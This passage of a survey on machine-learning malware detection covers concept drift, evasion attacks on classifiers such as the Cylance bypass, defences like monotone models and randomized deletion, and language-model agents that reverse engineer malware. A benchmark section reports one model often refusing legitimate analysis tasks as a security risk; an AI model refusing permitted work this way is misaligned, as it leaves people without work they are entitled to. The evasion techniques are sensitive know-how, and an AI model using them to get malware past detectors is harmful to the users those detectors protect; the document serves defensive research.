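A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has an AUT of 0.70, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. AUT makes detectors easy to compare but does not show how their performance changes over time. A detector whose F1 score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 has an AUT of 0.6, the same as one whose F1 score stays at 0.6 throughout.

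Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network with Drebin's features 0.64. The original papers would suggest the reverse order, since MaMaDroid's reported the highest score. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months, so a company that retrained often might still prefer it. Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms. Decay is easy to overlook when most errors are misses, because users complain about false alarms but often don't know about missed malware.

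In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that unrealistic tests hid losses of up to 50%. They found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files. That fits Joyce and colleagues' ROC score of 0.997 on files from the 12 weeks after their training data ended, although 12 weeks is a short time.

These tests also depend on correct dates, which are hard to get. KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps often used to study drift, dates one malicious app to January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale. A new app with an old date can end up in the training data, so that the detector is again trained on apps from after the training period.

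### Thirteen years of Android apps

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, from May 2026, used KronoDroid's apps from 2008 to 2020 to find out whether an outdated detector is also easier to attack. It tested seven types of model: two built from decision trees, one that compares each app with the most similar known apps, and four neural networks. Some models used static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others used dynamic features, which count the system calls an app makes while running.

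The study compared three ways of training. In the same-year test, models classified apps from the same year as their training data. In the cross-year test, models trained on one year classified apps from other years. In the cumulative test, models trained on all years up to a certain point classified later apps. The study also tried training on only the latest three years.

For the attack, the researchers calculated harmful changes on a simple logistic regression model and tried them on the other seven models. The table gives the results for apps run on real phones. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under attack, compared with the same-year test.

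| Features | Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fall since the same-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| Static | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Static | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 6.8 |
| Dynamic | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| Dynamic | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |
| Dynamic | Latest three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 17.5 |

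Cumulative training helped the models with static features a little but lowered the accuracy of those with dynamic features by almost nine points. The study suggests that old examples can interfere with learning about new apps. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the latest three years gave equally poor results. Tests on emulated phones showed the same pattern.

In the cross-year tests, accuracy under attack tended to fall further as the gap between training and test data grew. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Part of this fall is ordinary decay, since a model that misjudges more unaltered apps will usually misjudge more altered ones too. In several tests, but not all, accuracy under attack fell faster than ordinary accuracy, mainly for static features and models trained on the earliest years.

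The study's main limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that the attacks altered lists of features, not working apps. Deleting a permission from a list is easy, but an app that needs that permission to steal text messages would stop working without it. Dynamic features may also have seemed strong because the test let the attack change each system-call count by at most one. A second attack method failed every time only because rounding its changes to valid values removed nearly all of them.

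### The price of staying up to date

The obvious remedy is to retrain on a schedule, but new training files need labels. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the benefits and drawbacks of several remedies over their two test years.

| Remedy | Apps to label | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Retrain monthly on every new app | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Retrain monthly on the 10% it is least sure of | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
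| Retrain monthly on the 1% it is least sure of | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Abstain on doubtful apps | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

By one estimate, an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling every app would take 900 days, longer than the two years in which the apps appeared. Labelling only the 1% that Drebin is least certain about would take nine days and give it more than half of the improvement. Researchers call this method *active learning*. Because analysts label only the files that the detector is uncertain about, they can miss a new kind of malware that it classifies as harmless with high confidence.

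Labels from antivirus products are cheaper, but earlier research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues found that they take about a year to settle. A company that retrains every month must therefore either use labels that may still change or leave out the newest malware, which it most needs to learn about. The figures in the table are optimistic because the researchers used labels that had already settled. Frequent retraining also gives attackers more chances to get poisoned files into the training data.

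A detector that abstains needs no new labels, but someone has to deal with the files it sets aside. Drebin set aside 10,283 apps, about one in seven, which would take an average company more than four months to inspect. MaMaDroid set aside 3,595, and its score fell, probably because many of its mistakes were made with high confidence.

Changing the mix of malicious and benign apps in the original training data requires no extra labels. When half of MaMaDroid's training apps were malicious instead of a tenth, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53. It missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, which would create more work for analysts later.

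### Retraining only when the files change

A *drift detector* compares new files with older ones and signals when they differ enough to justify retraining. It does not need labels. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested three such methods on malware from KronoDroid. The method that generally did best draws a boundary around most of the files in a batch of 50 and calculates

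r = files outside the boundary / files inside it

It then applies the same boundary to the next batch. Suppose 5 files in the first batch lie outside the boundary and 45 lie inside, so r is 0.11. If 15 files in the next batch lie outside and 35 inside, r rises to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.2, this change of 0.32 counts as drift, and the classifier is retrained on the new batch.

A neural network that never retrained had an accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 96.7% for one that retrained on every batch. With the three drift detectors, accuracy was between 93.8% and 94.9%, and the network retrained 58% to 69% less often than it would have on every batch.

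The task was easier than malware detection because the models had to tell one malware family from another, with no harmless files included. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its results on the test files, so they describe the accuracies as an upper bound. But the tests may understate how much drift reduces accuracy, because half the files in each test came from a comparison family and were the same every time. If the network that was never retrained got all of those right, it recognised only 65% of the files from the changing family.

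These methods mainly reduce computation. When they detect drift, someone still has to label new files before the classifier can learn from them, and in the experiment the labels were available immediately. Because these methods use only features, they would also miss the real drift in the packer example, where the files look the same and only the share of malicious ones has changed. Yang, Lie and Papernot show in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attackers can target drift detectors too.

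### Whether AI-written malware speeds up drift

If a language model can rewrite a malicious program in minutes, criminals could change their files faster than companies can label them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five malware families that use AI. Google had seen three of them in real operations and considered the other two experimental.

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, comes closest to malware that causes its own drift. One version was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire source code every hour to avoid detection. But the program was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that replaced the code in some copies, and Google judged that the program could not yet break into a victim's computer. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine, uses a language model to generate the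 commands it needs to collect documents. Static analysis therefore cannot find those commands in the file, but a behavioural detector can still observe the program copying the documents and sending them out.

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had reported that AI coding tools had sped up the development of polymorphic malware, which changes its code from copy to copy. It also described two programs used against Ukrainian organisations that contained large amounts of useless AI-written code as camouflage. One of them, LONGSTREAM, checks 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. Such padding is easy to add and changes a file's size, text and byte counts, so it could shift P(x), the distribution of a static detector's inputs. Google still called much of this activity experimental.

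*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, 2026) found few such programs in use. Unit 42, a security company's research team, collected 405 malware samples linked to AI, some only by having "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' endpoints. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. The company's products detected all 12 with existing methods.

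Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was partly written with AI. Its developer produced seven versions in six days, which Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. But all seven shared underlying code, and they disabled Windows Defender and deleted backups in similar ways. A hash of one version won't match the others, but the changes between versions need not cause much drift for a detector that measures behaviour.

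The count of 12 has several weaknesses as evidence. Palo Alto Networks sells the products it reports as successful, and it can see only what those products record. Its endpoint data end in June 2025, more than a year before the report came out and about when Google first found PROMPTFLUX. The team also searched for exact hashes. A program that rewrote itself on each computer would have a different hash every time, so the search would miss the malware most likely to speed up drift.

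Honest programmers also use AI, so a detector that learned to treat features of AI-written code, such as long explanatory comments, as signs of malware might soon flag many harmless scripts. Neither company measured how quickly detectors lose accuracy. Researchers could test this directly by training one detector on files from before AI coding tools became common and another on recent files, then comparing how fast each loses accuracy over the following year.

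## Malware altered to look harmless, and defences against it

The useless code in LONGSTREAM changes what a static detector measures but not what the program does. Making such changes to get past a particular detector is called evasion, like putting stickers on road signs to fool an image classifier. Programs are harder to alter than pictures. A picture is still usable after a few pixels change, but changing one byte of a program's instructions can make it crash, which stops the malware from working.

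The malware author has more freedom in another respect. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that nobody looks at a program's bytes, so a change does not have to be small to go unnoticed. A criminal can double the size of a file with junk and lose nothing. The permitted changes therefore include all those that leave the program working, whereas most image research permits only small ones.

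### Features that no program has

An attacker who uses a model's gradient to decide which features to change is working in the *feature space*, the set of all possible lists of feature values. The attacker then needs an actual file with the chosen values, and there may not be one. For example, no file could result from lowering the entropy from 7.8 to 5 while leaving the byte histogram unchanged, because entropy is calculated from the histogram. Some other lists match only files that no longer do what the malware did.

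Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what a change to a real object has to satisfy:

1. *Available transformations.* The attacker can make the change automatically. For instance, they may be able to add code but not remove it.
2. *Preserved semantics.* The altered program still does its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the framework relies on a chosen set of tests.
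3. *Plausibility.* A person who inspects the result finds nothing odd.
4. *Robustness to preprocessing.* The change survives any automatic clean-up before the model sees the file, such as the removal of unused code.

One earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a defender could have undone the change with a simple check for permissions the app never used.

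Real changes also have side effects. If x is the original list of features and δ the change the attacker wants, the altered program has the features

x + δ + η

where η stands for everything else that had to change to keep the program valid. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.2 and flags anything above zero. The attacker wants to add a screen typical of shopping apps, which has a weight of −1.5 and should lower the score to −0.3. But the screen's code needs a network permission and a library, with weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The real score is 0.2, and the detector still flags the app. Side effects can also help the attacker, who usually can't predict them exactly.

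Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a program can fool a model only if some permitted list of features does, but that finding such a list does not guarantee that the attacker can build a matching program. The attacker can be sure of building one only if they can set every feature at will, as with pixels. Tests that alter only lists of features, such as the one on KronoDroid's apps, can therefore make a detector look weaker than it is.

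Using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two detectors, Drebin and a hardened version of it that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure the added code never ran. Every malicious app that their software managed to process got past both detectors, usually after less than 100 seconds of work. The hardened version did force them to change more features, but one piece of code can add many features, so the extra effort was small.

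That attacker knew everything about the detectors, and the success rate leaves out apps on which the software failed. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but they didn't check every function. *REPLICANT* (2026) nevertheless describes such transplants as the most established way to alter working Android malware. It trains a program to choose the pieces, so the attacker doesn't have to start a new search for every file.

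Tests on real files can mislead too. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows detectors, warns that some published attacks corrupt the files they alter, which makes a detector look weaker than it is. A detector can also look stronger than it is if it reads only part of each file. It may appear to resist added content only because that content lies outside the part it reads, but malicious code could lie there as well.

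### The Cylance case

In July 2019, an attack using much cruder changes succeeded against a commercial antivirus product from Cylance, which classified programs with a neural network. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the model treated text from a popular video game as strong evidence that a file was harmless. The researchers added such text to malicious files, which ran as before. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The method worked on all ten of the top malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

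Cylance had put the game on a list of exceptions. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had done so after false alarms, and that later training had biased the model itself in the game's favour.

The researchers did not warn Cylance before publishing their report, so the company learned of the problem on the day of publication, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). SC Media reports that Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the method as a "universal bypass", and the company's own tests gave a success rate of 50%. Three days later, Cylance distributed a fix that added tamper checks to the software that reads files, enabled the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

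Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem, but Skylight Cyber wrote in September that the method still worked on the home edition. Skylight had been unable to check the business edition. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific text and make similar tricks harder to find. It judged that attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by exploiting the remaining features, and advised security companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

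The altered files still contained all the evidence of harm, but signs of harmlessness that anybody could copy outweighed it in the model's scoring. A publisher's certificate can reasonably lower a file's score because a criminal has to steal one or obtain it by fraud, which is much harder than adding text.

### Models that give no credit for added content

A *monotone* classifier never lowers its score when a feature rises. Take two features, both of them counts: *a* is the number of functions a program imports for tampering with other programs, and *b* is the number of phrases in it that are common in games. An ordinary model might learn

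z = 0.8a − 0.1b − 1

A malicious file with a = 4 and b = 0 has z = 2.2 and a score of 0.90. If the attacker adds 40 game phrases, z falls to −1.8 and the score to 0.14.

A monotone model has the form z = ua + vb + c, where neither u nor v may be negative. Added content can only raise the two counts, to a′ ≥ a and b′ ≥ b. The change in z is then

z′ − z = u(a′ − a) + v(b′ − b) ≥ 0

because neither term can be negative. However much the attacker adds, the score cannot fall.

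The drawback is that the model can no longer use real evidence that a file is harmless. A legitimate game with anti-cheat software might also have a = 4, along with 40 game phrases. The ordinary model gives it a score of 0.14. A monotone model with u = 0.8, v = 0 and c = −1 gives it 0.90, the same score as the malware. The owner must either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss the malware.

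Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this trade-off on programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They considered in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature. A malware author can easily import an extra function but can't easily remove one that the malware uses. By contrast, anyone can remove a signature but few can obtain one from a trusted publisher, so the researchers set the signature feature to 1 when the publisher had *not* signed the file. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of eight of the thirteen feature groups.

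With thresholds set for about 1% false alarms, the monotone model caught 61.9% of malware on average, and an ordinary model with all the features caught 74.6%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". They also tried flagging a file if either model flagged it, with stricter thresholds to keep false alarms near 1%, and caught 73%. The monotone model accounted for 56 points of that, and an attacker could not reduce that share with the easy changes the researchers had considered. The other 17 points depended on the ordinary model, which an attacker could still fool.

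Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 and likewise runs monotone models beside ordinary ones, because the monotone models detect less malware on their own. In 2019 it reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of its monotone models blocked malware that no other model had stopped. These models ignore certificates, so they can catch signed malware such as the LockerGoga ransomware.

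The proof also requires features that added content cannot lower, which rules out many common ones. The three-feature classifier described near the beginning used *r*, the share of a file that looks like random data. If 900 kilobytes of a one-megabyte file look random, *r* is 0.9. Adding a megabyte of plain text halves *r* to 0.45, although the number of random-looking bytes stays the same. The EMBER features include many such proportions. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotone neural network on them, it withstood every attack on only 71.5% of malicious files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

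Networks that read raw bytes have had similar trouble. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) banned negative weights and reported that this cut successful evasion by malware to almost zero. But according to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies got past a version of MalConv with this restriction by adding content to the end of files. If added content lowers the score, some part of the system is not monotone. The network in *Mal2GCN*, which works from a map of which functions in a program call which others, fully resisted added code only when neither of its two parts had negative weights.

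*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the principle to recordings of a program's behaviour, where each new action can only raise the score. A program therefore can't lower its score by doing harmless things afterwards, which suits a monitor on an endpoint. The drawback is that the score of a harmless program left running for weeks can also only rise.

This guarantee fits attackers' habits better than the others available for malware detectors, because adding content is the easiest change to make and the guarantee holds for any amount of it. It does not cover replacing or removing existing content. Gimenez and colleagues note that criminals who rent or buy malware may not have its source code, which makes removing an imported function difficult. The original author has the source code and so does not face this difficulty.

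### ERDALT and swapped functions

Suppose a program can open a file with either of two nearly equivalent functions, and malware uses the first more often. Replacing one call to the first function with a call to the second lowers the first function's call count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. A monotone model that gives the first function more weight will then give the program a lower score, even though the program does the same thing. If the model used the sum of the two counts instead, the swap would not change the score.

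ERDALT, the system that Gimenez and colleagues developed at the research institutes Inria and CISPA, learns such sums from examples of attacks. Its first layer, L, combines the original features by addition and multiplication by fixed weights. Training pushes L to satisfy

L(δ) ≥ 0

for every change δ that an attack in the examples made to the features. A monotone network then calculates the score from the output of L. If an attacker makes several of these changes in a row, the total effect on the output is

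L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

so the score cannot fall. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any detector which resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably chosen features. Monotone models therefore do not have to be less accurate in principle. The difficulty is finding the right features.

The guarantee requires a complete list of the changes attackers can make, which nobody has, and each change must have the same effect on the features of every program. In the experiments, the systems learned from 1,033 altered files. The researchers then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files, with a limit of one minute per attack. All the models in the table used EMBER features.

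| Model | ROC score | Files on which every attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |
| Random forest on features that no example attack had lowered | 0.952 | 100% |

The random forest in the last row, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did better than ERDALT on both measures, even though its only protection was the choice of features. This test gives no reason to prefer ERDALT's more elaborate design, though it may help against other attacks.

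The researchers also tried a stricter approach that needed no examples. They chose 40 features by hand that an attacker without the source code could hardly lower. Monotone boosted trees with these features withstood every attack but had a ROC score of only 0.762. Ordinary boosted trees with the same 40 features scored 0.923 and withstood every attack on 99% of files. On this evidence, most of the protection came from the features, and the monotone trees' formal guarantee added little protection while greatly lowering the ROC score.

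Even where none of the 200 files evaded detection, the true rate of evasion could still be about 1.5%. The attacks also came from a single software package, so the test provides little evidence about tricks that the package does not contain.

### Voting after random deletion

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's classification of a particular input. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) produces such certificates for malware detectors that take raw bytes as input. The system deletes each byte of a file at random with probability p, classifies what is left, repeats this many times, and returns the majority classification.

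Let m be the share of votes for "malicious", and suppose the attacker replaces r bytes of the file. In any one round, the system deletes all r of them with probability p^r. What remains is then exactly what the same deletions would have left of the original file, so the vote is the same. The attacker can influence only the other rounds, whose share is 1 − p^r. Even if all of these had voted "malicious" and now vote "harmless", the new share m′ satisfies

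m′ ≥ m − (1 − p^r)

The verdict stands as long as this is at least one half:

m − 1 + p^r ≥ 0.5

p^r ≥ 1.5 − m

Now take logarithms. Because p is less than 1, log p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The largest whole number of edits that the certificate covers is therefore

r = floor(log(1.5 − m) / log p)

Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula holds if the attacker also inserts or deletes bytes.

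With p = 0.995 and m = 0.99, the formula gives log 0.51 / log 0.995 = 134.3, so the certificate covers 134 edited bytes, or about 0.013% of a one-megabyte file. Even a unanimous vote would raise this only to 138 bytes. To cover more, the system has to delete more of the file, but at p = 0.995 each vote already uses only about 5,000 of the million bytes.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with MalConv on a public collection of Windows programs.

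| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median number of edited bytes covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

A detector can lose 99.5% of every file and still be right 96.5% of the time. Accuracy fell further on a second collection, from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%. Changing the share of votes needed for each verdict can raise the median guarantee for malicious files to 582 bytes without loss of accuracy, but it weakens the guarantees for harmless files, which attackers have little reason to alter. Because the system can only estimate m from a sample of votes, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

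Unlike the monotone guarantee, the certificate covers every kind of edit, but only a small number of edits per file. A ten-kilobyte file has more than 10⁶⁰⁶ variants within 128 edits, nearly all of which would be broken programs that no criminal would send. The game text that fooled Cylance's product was about 60 kilobytes even after the researchers trimmed it, roughly 450 times the 134 bytes in the example.

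Huang and colleagues defend the limit by comparing it with ordinary signatures. When they ran a widely used set of detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a change small enough that the certificate might cover it. The point is fair for signatures, but an attacker facing a smoothed model has no reason to stop at 128 bytes.

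The method may still help against attacks that its guarantee does not cover. In tests with six published attacks, it resisted four better than the undefended model did. Four of the six made far more edits than a certificate could cover, so any protection against those was observed in tests rather than proven.

### Adversarial training while malware changes

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples altered to fool it, does not prove that the model will resist attack. *REPLICANT* nevertheless counts it among the few defences that have held up consistently in tests. In malware detection, however, a model that has learned to resist altered versions of older files may not resist altered versions of newer ones.

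*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied this with AdvDA, a detector designed for concept drift. AdvDA turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month it trains on older labelled files, from March to May 2024, and 500 labelled files from the current month. A second network is trained to tell old files from new ones, and the first is trained to represent files in a way that makes this difficult, so that what it learned from the old malware also applies to the new. Li, Akil and Bertino tested each update on the following month's malware, five times between August and December 2024.

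The first of the two attacks was projected gradient descent, the method described earlier for pictures. It had full access to the model and changed each pixel of a program's image by at most 2/255. The second, MalGuise, altered actual programs by rerouting some of their internal function calls and adding instructions that had no effect. It was guided only by the detector's scores and could enlarge a file by at most 5%.

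The table gives averages over the five months and three false alarm rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Attacked examples used in training | Success of the image attack | Success of MalGuise | Detection rate on unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Altered images of old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| New programs altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Old and new programs altered by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

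Training against either attack worked well against that attack but gave no useful protection against the other. The image attack spreads small changes over the whole image, whereas MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. Training also failed to protect against a stronger version of the image attack. When the permitted change per pixel rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the success rate against the model in the second row rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training on changes of up to 8/255 reduced the success rate to 12.1%, but it also reduced the detection rate on unaltered malware to 57.5%.

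The largest improvement in the study, from 100% to 3.2%, matters least to a company facing criminals, because the image attack works in the feature space and produces no program. A real program would not run if nearly every byte were changed to match the altered image. The fall from 13% to 5.1% is smaller, but it concerns files that are meant to work. Achieving it barely reduced the detection rate and raised the average training time for each monthly update only from about 15 to 46 minutes. Adding altered versions of the old programs as well took more than 18 hours and cut the detection rate by more than half.

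MalGuise's low success against the undefended detector is partly due to how the detector and the test were designed. The researchers also tried it on MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that AdvDA's network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs, responds to the overall structure of an image and so tends to miss small local changes. The test also included only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught before it was altered. At the strictest setting, this left just 54 files in one month, and they were probably the easiest to recognise.

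For future work, Li and colleagues propose training a separate model against each kind of attack and flagging a file if any model flags it. An attacker would then have to get the same file past every model. But the models' false alarms would add up, so each would need a stricter threshold and would catch less malware.

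## Language models that analyse suspected malware

A detector's score does not explain what a program does. When the score is inconclusive, a company may ask an expert to *reverse engineer* the program, which means studying the finished file to work out how it functions. Security companies now give some of this work to language models.

Compiling a program discards the programmer's comments and often the names of functions. A *decompiler* reconstructs approximate source code from the compiled program, which a person or a language model can then read. An AI analyst is an agent that goes through this code function by function, checks its findings with other tools, collects evidence and writes a report that ends with a verdict.

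Suppose a program imports Windows functions for listing and stopping other programs. A classifier that measures imports would record the same ability in Windows' own Task Manager. A language model can follow the code and find that the program compares the name of each running program with a list of antivirus products and stops any that match. A human expert can then check this finding by looking up the function cited in the model's report, but can't check a classifier's score of 0.86 this way.

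### Project Ire step by step

In August 2025, Microsoft announced a prototype that classifies programs without any information about where they came from. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how it works:

1. Automatic tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining.
2. Two analysis programs, angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the *control flow graph*, a map of which pieces of code can run after which.
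3. A language model works through the important functions. It can call on several decompilers, a sandbox and a search of technical documentation, and it summarises what each function does.
4. Ire adds each result to a "chain of evidence", a log that lets a person trace how it reached its conclusion.
5. A validator compares the claims in the report with this log, drawing on statements by Microsoft's own reverse engineers.
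6. Ire writes the final report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

One file in Microsoft's tests was a tool that shut down antivirus software. Ire found the code that did this but mistook another function for a defence against debugging. The validator flagged that claim as unsupported, and the verdict did not depend on it. *LCC-LLM* (2026), which proposes another system of this kind, likewise warns that general-purpose models make claims about malware that the code does not support.

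A validator can catch such claims but can't confirm that the verdict is right. An AI system that reports a flaw in a program can often prove the flaw exists by making the program crash. Microsoft points out that malware classification has no comparable automatic test, because much of what software does, such as resisting reverse engineering, is consistent with both malicious and legitimate software.

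### Two tests with very different results

Microsoft tested Ire on Windows drivers and then on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify.

| Files | Precision | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Files that other systems could not settle | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The harder files had been waiting for human experts. As in Kaya and colleagues' study, earlier checks had removed the easy cases. These files were also newer than the language models' training data. But the drivers came from public sources, so the models may have read about some of them in training. All the harmless drivers came from Windows Update, which might have made them easier to tell apart from a collection of drivers that attackers use.

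The three rates in the second test imply that a little over half of the files were malicious. Ire therefore caught nearly 600 malicious files, missed more than 1,600 and flagged about 70 harmless ones. Ire would save experts some work, but its "benign" verdicts would be nearly worthless on such files. If malware made up only 1.16% of the files, the share Bridges and colleagues used, Ire's precision would fall from 89% to 7%.

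Microsoft says Ire's report on one piece of malware from an advanced hacking group was strong enough to justify automatic blocking. The project's current page, *Project Ire*, gives the same driver results and no newer ones, and says Ire will become part of Defender as Binary Analyzer.

### How well newer models read unfamiliar programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) found, using a test called SRE-Bench, that language models have improved a great deal since then. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch so that none could be in a model's training data. The programs average about 17,000 lines and include network software, games and imitation malware. The researchers compiled them in different ways and protected some with methods that hinder analysis. This produced 262 files with six tasks each, for a total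 of 1,572.

A side experiment shows why the programs had to be new. Two models fully solved all eight versions of a compression program that differed from public code by about 200 lines, usually in about ten minutes and for less than $3. GPT-5.5 solved three of eight versions of an original compression program of realistic size, at an average cost of $24.

The main results cover eight public models with their safeguards on. The averages exclude runs that ended in a refusal or exceeded the amount of text the model can handle.

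| Model | Files graded | Average score out of 6 | Files fully solved | Average score on malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 149 | 5.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 80 | 2.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 60 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 32 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 10 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.00 |
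| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.00 |

GPT-6 Astra fully solved 82% of the files it could be graded on, but only 57% of all 262 files, mainly because it often refused the work as a security risk. The task was to undo everything the malware had done without damaging the user's own data, and incomplete solutions received no credit, so the other models' low scores on malware don't show that they failed to recognise it.

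Protection against analysis, which real malware often has, separated the models most clearly. It cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10. With safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of files on an average attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. SRE-Bench's grader can identify the correct attempt, but a security company examining an unknown file has no such grader and would have to pick the correct attempt some other way.

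Cost also limits where language models can do this analysis. GPT-6 Astra was the cheapest of the stronger models, at $13.50 and 18 minutes per file. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious samples a day, and analysing all of them at that price would cost almost $10 million a day. Deciding whether a file is malicious takes less work than SRE-Bench's tasks, but a company would still want to use cheaper methods for most files.

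### Scoring a model's claims by rule

One cheaper method is to give a model a prepared summary of the file, including its imports and readable text, and ask for a verdict in a single step. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, estimates the cost at $3 to $6 per 1,000 files. MARS also offers an alternative in which the model only lists claims about the program and fixed rules calculate the verdict. Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and

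score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model outputs the claims that a program uses functions for tampering with other programs (weight 2.2, severity 4, multiplier 1.25) and that it sets itself to run when the computer starts (weight 2.0, severity 3, multiplier 1). The score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1 = 4.75. For Gemma4-31B, one of the models tested, a score of at least 2.1 means "suspicious" and a score of at least 4.2 means "malicious", so the verdict is "malicious". If the model adds a claim that the program comes from a known publisher (weight −1.5, severity 3), the score falls to 3.25 and the verdict changes to "suspicious".

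The rules let an analyst see that the publisher claim changed the verdict, and change that claim's weight without running the model again, but they don't check whether a claim is true. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including those based on claims from two models that their provider had since withdrawn.

On 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, however, all six models were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave the verdict themselves. The rules did not make verdicts more stable either, because a model may list different claims each time it analyses the same file. A company that only needs a verdict would do better to ask the model for one directly.

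The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the models understood the programs. A conventional classifier that used only processor type, file size, entropy, and whether a file was packed or signed did about as well as the average language model giving direct verdicts. In this collection, 88% of the Windows programs for older 32-bit processors were malicious, compared with 14% of those for 64-bit ones.

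### Text written for the analyst

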